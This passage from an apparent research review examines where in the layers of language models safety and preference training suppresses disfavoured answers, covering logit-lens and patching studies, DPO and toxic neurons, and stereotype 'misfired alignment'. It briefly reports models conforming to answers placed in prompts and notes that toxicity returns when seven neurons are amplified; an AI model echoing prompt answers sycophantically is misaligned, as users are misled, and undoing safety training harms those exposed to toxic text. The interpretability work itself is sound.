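The logit lens showed a clear preference only in later layers. In runs with the wrong answer in the prompt, the right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability fell to 8% in both models, at a relative depth of 0.85 in LLaMA-2 13B and 0.91 in Mistral 7B. In runs with the right answer in the prompt, its share ended at 77% in LLaMA-2 13B and 76% in Mistral 7B. Both models therefore favoured whichever answer was in the prompt, which looks more like conformity than rejection, despite the paper's title. Marín acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between the two and proposes a further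 run with an unrelated token.

Marín also patched activations from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. Recovery averaged about zero in LLaMA-2 13B, and no group of layers gave consistent recovery in Mistral 7B. Marín suggests that the effect may be spread over many layers, or that single-layer patching missed a local cause. But a patch close to the output should give nearly full recovery under any account, so a null result at every depth suggests that the patch did not replace the relevant state or that the recovery score was unstable. The result is therefore poor evidence for any of the accounts.

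### Smooth averages and abrupt switches

Most of these layer-wise curves average over many prompts, and an average can fall gradually even if every prompt switches in a single step. For example, if five prompts each switch from a logit gap of +3 to −3 at a different layer, the average gap falls in five steps of 1.2.

| Gap after layer | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
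| Prompt 2 | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Prompt 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Prompt 4 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Prompt 5 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +3.0 | +1.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −3.0 |

Five prompts that all lost 1.2 logits at every layer would give exactly the same average. If $F(l)$ is the share of prompts that have switched by layer $l$, and each switch takes the gap from $G$ to $-G$, the average is

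$$\bar{g}(l) = G\,\bigl(1 - 2F(l)\bigr).$$

The slope then shows only how the switching layers are distributed, so in the example it would be wrong to conclude that five layers each suppress the value a little in every prompt.

An abrupt change in the average is more informative than a gradual one. If the average falls from +3 to −3 in one layer, and no prompt goes beyond those limits, every prompt must have switched at that layer. The one-layer jump at which answers became readable in *The Shape of Wisdom* is therefore better evidence that prompts change at the same depth than a slope is that each prompt changes gradually. Patching curves can also hide abrupt changes, so the rise in recovery over layers 12 to 18 in the panel experiments could be an average of prompts that each recover at a single but different layer.

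Accuracy curves are particularly prone to this problem because a single answer is either right or wrong. Halawi and colleagues' falling curves show how many more answers have become wrong by each layer. They would slope downwards even if each answer changed abruptly, so they can't show whether the logit gaps narrowed gradually.

| Study | Results for single prompts | Results only as averages |
|---|---|---|
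| Halawi and colleagues | Examples of attention patterns | Accuracy by layer, effects of ablation |
| Jiao and colleagues | Which rule each wrong answer followed | Probe and lens readings, effects of masking heads |
| Ma and colleagues in *CoRect* | Two rank curves, and whether and when each of 500 prompts lost the answer | Benchmark scores |
| Farahani and colleagues | None by layer | Steering effects, attention and probabilities by layer |
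| Marín | None by layer | Angles, lengths, probe accuracy and lens preferences |

Marín warns that the two differences are equal in length only on average. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the ratio of their lengths had a standard deviation of 0.22 across questions.

Averaging the *CoRect* results across prompts could obscure much of what happens in individual prompts. If the 154 earlier losses were spread evenly over ten layers, the share of the 282 prompts with the document's answer ranked first would fall by about 5 percentage points at each of those layers and by 45 points at the final layer. Someone who saw only the average might describe a gradual decline followed by a gate, even if no single prompt went through both.

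Researchers can check for this by plotting the spread as well as the mean. In the example, the gaps at layer 22 have a standard deviation of 2.9 logits if the switches are abrupt and zero if every prompt declines at the same rate. Researchers can also align the prompts by their switching layers before averaging. If the switches are abrupt, the average will then show a sharp drop instead of a slope. With noisy data, choosing each prompt's largest drop will produce a small sharp drop in the average even if the decline is gradual. To avoid that, they could find the switching layer with one wording of the question and measure the drop with another.

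This check is harder for values because single questions in the survey experiments were too noisy to interpret alone. In Tulu, the lens gap on sensitive topics grew from layer 12 to layer 17, which could come from a gradual change in each question or from abrupt changes at different layers for different questions. Asking each question in many wordings would reduce the noise enough to compare single questions, if the switch happens at similar depths across wordings.

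## Toxic continuations after preference training

Most of the experiments so far compare two prompts in one model. Research on toxic language instead compares a copy of a model saved before safety training with a copy saved after it, using the same prompt for both. The disfavoured value is the toxic word that the earlier copy would have written, and that copy's run is the matched control. Using the same prompt avoids a recurring problem in the experiments with forbidden words, where a probe could distinguish the runs by the wording of their prompts.

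### The training objective

The toxicity studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to RLHF. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is the penalty on drift, the goal is

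$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right).$$

The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For a toxic response $d$ and a harmless one $e$, this gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(d|x)}{\pi(e|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e|x)} - \frac{r(x,e)-r(x,d)}{\beta}.$$

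When each response is a single token, the two logarithms are the logit gaps after and before training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward that is 0.3 lower for the toxic word than for its rival reduces the gap by 3, which cuts the toxic word's odds against its rival by a factor of about 20. Even perfect training would not reduce the word's probability to zero.

DPO reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of responses, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and minimises

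$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so a model can reduce it by making the preferred response more likely, the rejected one less likely, or both. The formula also contains only output probabilities. It doesn't favour one layer over another, so only experiments can show where the change takes place.

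### Small changes over many layers

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They first trained a linear probe on the last layer to detect toxic comments, then looked for MLP neurons that write in the probe's direction. Each neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is its output vector and the activation $m_i$ depends on how well the stream matches its input vector $k_i$. Several of the neurons most aligned with the probe raised the logits of swear words and insults.

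The researchers then trained the model on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Preference training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001 (below 0.001 for the output matrix). The toxic neurons' output vectors stayed almost the same, but the neurons fired less. On 295 prompts that had led to a particular swear word before training, the logit lens showed the middle and later MLPs promoting that word far less.

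Lee and colleagues traced the weaker firing to a shift in the residual stream. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, the stream had moved in a consistent direction, out of the region that activates the neuron. Much of this shift came from barely active neurons in earlier layers. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If its activation is −0.1 and training changes its output vector by $\delta$, it adds an extra $-0.1\,\delta$ to the stream. More than 70,000 neurons come before layer 19, so these tiny contributions can add up.

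The reduction in toxicity builds up from small changes in many layers, starting well before the last one, which is evidence for gradual suppression. But the toxic word loses probability partly because later neurons stop promoting it, so the result is hard to distinguish from early redirection.

When the researchers multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level, with no loss of fluency. This is good evidence that DPO did not erase the model's capacity for toxicity. It is weaker evidence that DPO works by reducing those neurons' activity, since amplifying them would probably make any version of the model more toxic. Subtracting the probe's direction at the last layer of the original model achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so a single late intervention can produce most of DPO's effect, although DPO itself did not work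 that way.

The training data may also have influenced the result. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to find the toxic neurons. Training therefore penalised text produced by steering the model in the probe's direction, and using toxic text from other sources might have affected different neurons.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

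Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction comes from the toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO, then went back to the original models and set selected neurons to their average activations after training. The table gives the toxicity scores. (They used a different classifier, so the GPT-2 scores differ slightly from those above.)

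| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |

The most toxic neurons explain at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much less each neuron wrote along the toxicity probe's direction $w$ after training:

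$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{before}} v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}} v_i^{\text{after}}\right)\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model contributed less to toxicity, and the rest contributed more. The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups produced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

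Those percentages overstate how well the groups explain DPO, because the researchers selected only the neurons that moved in the helpful direction. If training had shifted every neuron at random, about half would have written less toxicity, and patching only that half would still have made the text less toxic. As a check, the researchers patched the neurons that had moved the other way, and toxicity rose in all four models. A better control would apply random shifts of the same size and then patch only the helpful half. Patching all the neurons together would show how much of DPO's net effect passes through the MLPs.

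The groups' effects also aren't additive. In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of the selected neurons, but patching them one after another achieved 3%, 9%, 29% and 44% of DPO's reduction. One likely reason is that the models always wrote their most probable token. If a swear word leads by 2 logits and each group reduces that lead by 0.6, patching three groups leaves the text unchanged and patching the fourth changes the word. The last group patched then appears to cause the whole change, whichever group it is.

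The net change in toxicity along the probe's direction was negligible in roughly the first ten layers, and the reduction generally grew towards the output. Yang and colleagues caution that this pattern could partly come from using a last-layer probe. Such a probe could miss earlier changes because of representational drift, as the logit lens can.

They also showed that adjusting 55% of the neurons by just 1%, in directions chosen from their output vectors, reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though it somewhat lowered the quality of the text. Like the last-layer subtraction in GPT-2, this doesn't show how DPO itself works.

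Applying this analysis to moral or cultural values would be harder. A single direction did not fully capture even toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2 medium, covering strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of the output vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. An opinion about divorce has no comparable list of words, so researchers would struggle even to identify the neurons that promote it.

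### Which layers the output depends on

Even if training changes the weights in every layer, a few layers may account for most of the reduction in toxicity, because some changes may cancel out or have no effect on the text. A direct test would restore the original weights in one block of layers at a time and measure how much toxicity returns. The reverse test would put the trained weights for that block into the original model. Yang and colleagues grouped neurons by direction, not by layer, so their patching results don't show which layers account for the reduction.

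The spread could also depend on how developers train the model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty on drift discourages large changes in any one place. They point to earlier research in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks added "wrappers" in the late layers, and note that ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The DPO objective doesn't require changes in many layers. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) applied it to one added layer and froze the original ones.

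In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred responses gained most from patches in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16, and little from patches in the early or late layers.

A larger effect from patching at layer 8 than at late layers would favour neither gradual suppression nor late gating, but the result is doubtful. A patch after the last layer should reproduce the tuned model's behaviour. If late patches have little effect, the two models barely differ in their preferences on these pairs, so there is little difference for the layer 8 effect to explain.

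The middle-layer patches may have disrupted the base model. At layer 9, the average effect was about 160 in log-probability, and a crude four-component approximation of the activations produced the same effect. If a disrupted model assigns low probability to every token, it will give a higher total log-probability to the response with fewer tokens. Comparing responses of equal length would show whether this happened.

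### Explicit evidence against a stereotype

Training against stereotypes can also make a model reject a conclusion that the text supports. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "misfired alignment" and measures it with 2,032 pairs of short stories. In one story, parents distrust a transgender woman as a babysitter because she has been a bad influence on their children. In the paired story, parents distrust a man for the same reason. A model should answer "yes" both times when asked whether the person is untrustworthy with children.

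A model misfires when it answers correctly about the man but says "no" about the transgender woman. Among pairs where the model got the man's version right, the misfire rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9% across 25 models, while human participants never made this error. The disfavoured answer is a fact about a story, but the pressure against it comes from a moral norm, so the results are more relevant to conflicts between values than to opinions a model withholds.

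To locate the effect, Deng and colleagues took 30 failures and 30 correctly answered pairs from each of three instruction-tuned models. They drew both sets from an experiment in which they put a warning before the story, beginning "It is not okay to assume" and naming an assumption about the group. They then applied the logit lens and zeroed the ten attention heads most specific to the failures.

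| Model | Failures where an earlier layer preferred "yes" | Layer with the largest gap | Failures corrected by removing ten heads | Correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 24 of 32 | 83% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 31 of 32 | 80% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97% | 61 of 62 | 17% | 87% |

The gap here is the difference between failures and controls in how much more strongly the model favours "yes" for one member of a pair than for the other. Deng and colleagues conclude that a late mechanism suppresses the supported answer and explicitly reject a gradual accumulation.

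The lens results are weaker than they look. None of the control runs could have switched from "yes" to "no", because every control ended in "yes". A lens biased towards "yes" in even one intermediate layer would also produce the pattern seen in the failures. Testing questions whose correct answer is "no" would show how often the lens reads "yes" in intermediate layers before an ordinary "no". The gap may also open at a different layer from the one where it is largest, which in Llama is only three quarters of the way through the network.

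Removing the heads provides causal evidence, at least in Llama and Mistral. In Gemma, it corrected 5 of the 30 failures and spoiled 4 of the 30 correct answers. But "yes" was the right answer in both sets, so any intervention that made the models say "yes" more often would have corrected failures without spoiling correct answers. Some of the heads may also only carry the added warning to the answer position, as the opinion heads did in the sycophancy experiments. In that case, removing them would restore the answer without showing that anything suppresses it near the output.

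Deng and colleagues also compared the tuned models with their base versions. This comparison matters because base models already showed a late change in letter counting. The late gap was much larger after tuning, and without the warning, Llama's misfire rate rose from 1.3% before tuning to 6.2% after. This rise could largely be a change in output bias. The base model answered "yes" to 98.4% of the questions about the non-stereotyped person, and a model that always answers "yes" never misfires. After tuning, Llama answered "yes" to only 67.9% of the questions about either person, and it made the opposite error just as often as it misfired.

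Gemma's misfire rate rose from 4.6% to 6.3%, while Mistral's fell from 12.3% to 5.7%. The researchers treat Mistral as inconclusive because its base version mostly answered "no" even about the non-stereotyped person.

The two kinds of measurement can both be right, even though their conclusion seems to contradict the toxicity studies. The logit lens may not show a change in the early layers until later neurons or heads respond to it, as the toxic neuron at layer 19 of GPT-2 did. Copying the residual stream from the base model into the tuned one, layer by layer at the answer position, would help distinguish such an early change from a gate that works independently near the output. The OLMo checkpoints from the survey experiments would allow the same test on refusals.

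### The same answers at different depths

The depth of the change may also vary between model families. *Wrong Before Right* (Jiaqi Deng, 2026) compared base and tuned models on 278 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation or a similar reversal of meaning. The middle layers often favoured the wrong answer, and the late layers corrected it. To avoid relying on the logit lens, Deng moved middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and measured how strongly they made the model produce the wrong word.

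| Model | Change in the middle layers' wrong preference after tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | about +0.01, not significant |
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | +0.14 to +0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.03, not significant |

All of these models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so the difference was not visible in their outputs. The wrong preference in Llama measured 0.72 with the raw logit lens and 0.023 with the transplanted activations. The two measures may not share a scale, but Deng warns that the lens exaggerates the effect in Llama, which is another reason to be cautious about the lens results on stereotypes.

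The late correction mattered for only some prompts. When Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the negation pairs fell from 98% to 95%. In the third of pairs with the strongest wrong preference, 11% of the answers changed, compared with none in the third with the weakest.

Training can also change this depth without changing the answers. Deng found that ordinary fine-tuning achieved perfect accuracy on new pairs but made the middle layers' wrong preference up to 2.8 times stronger. Adding a penalty on that preference during training weakened it by 67–70% with the same accuracy. When Deng trained models to reverse a preference, Qwen2.5 learned the reversal mainly in its late layers and Llama-3 in its middle ones.
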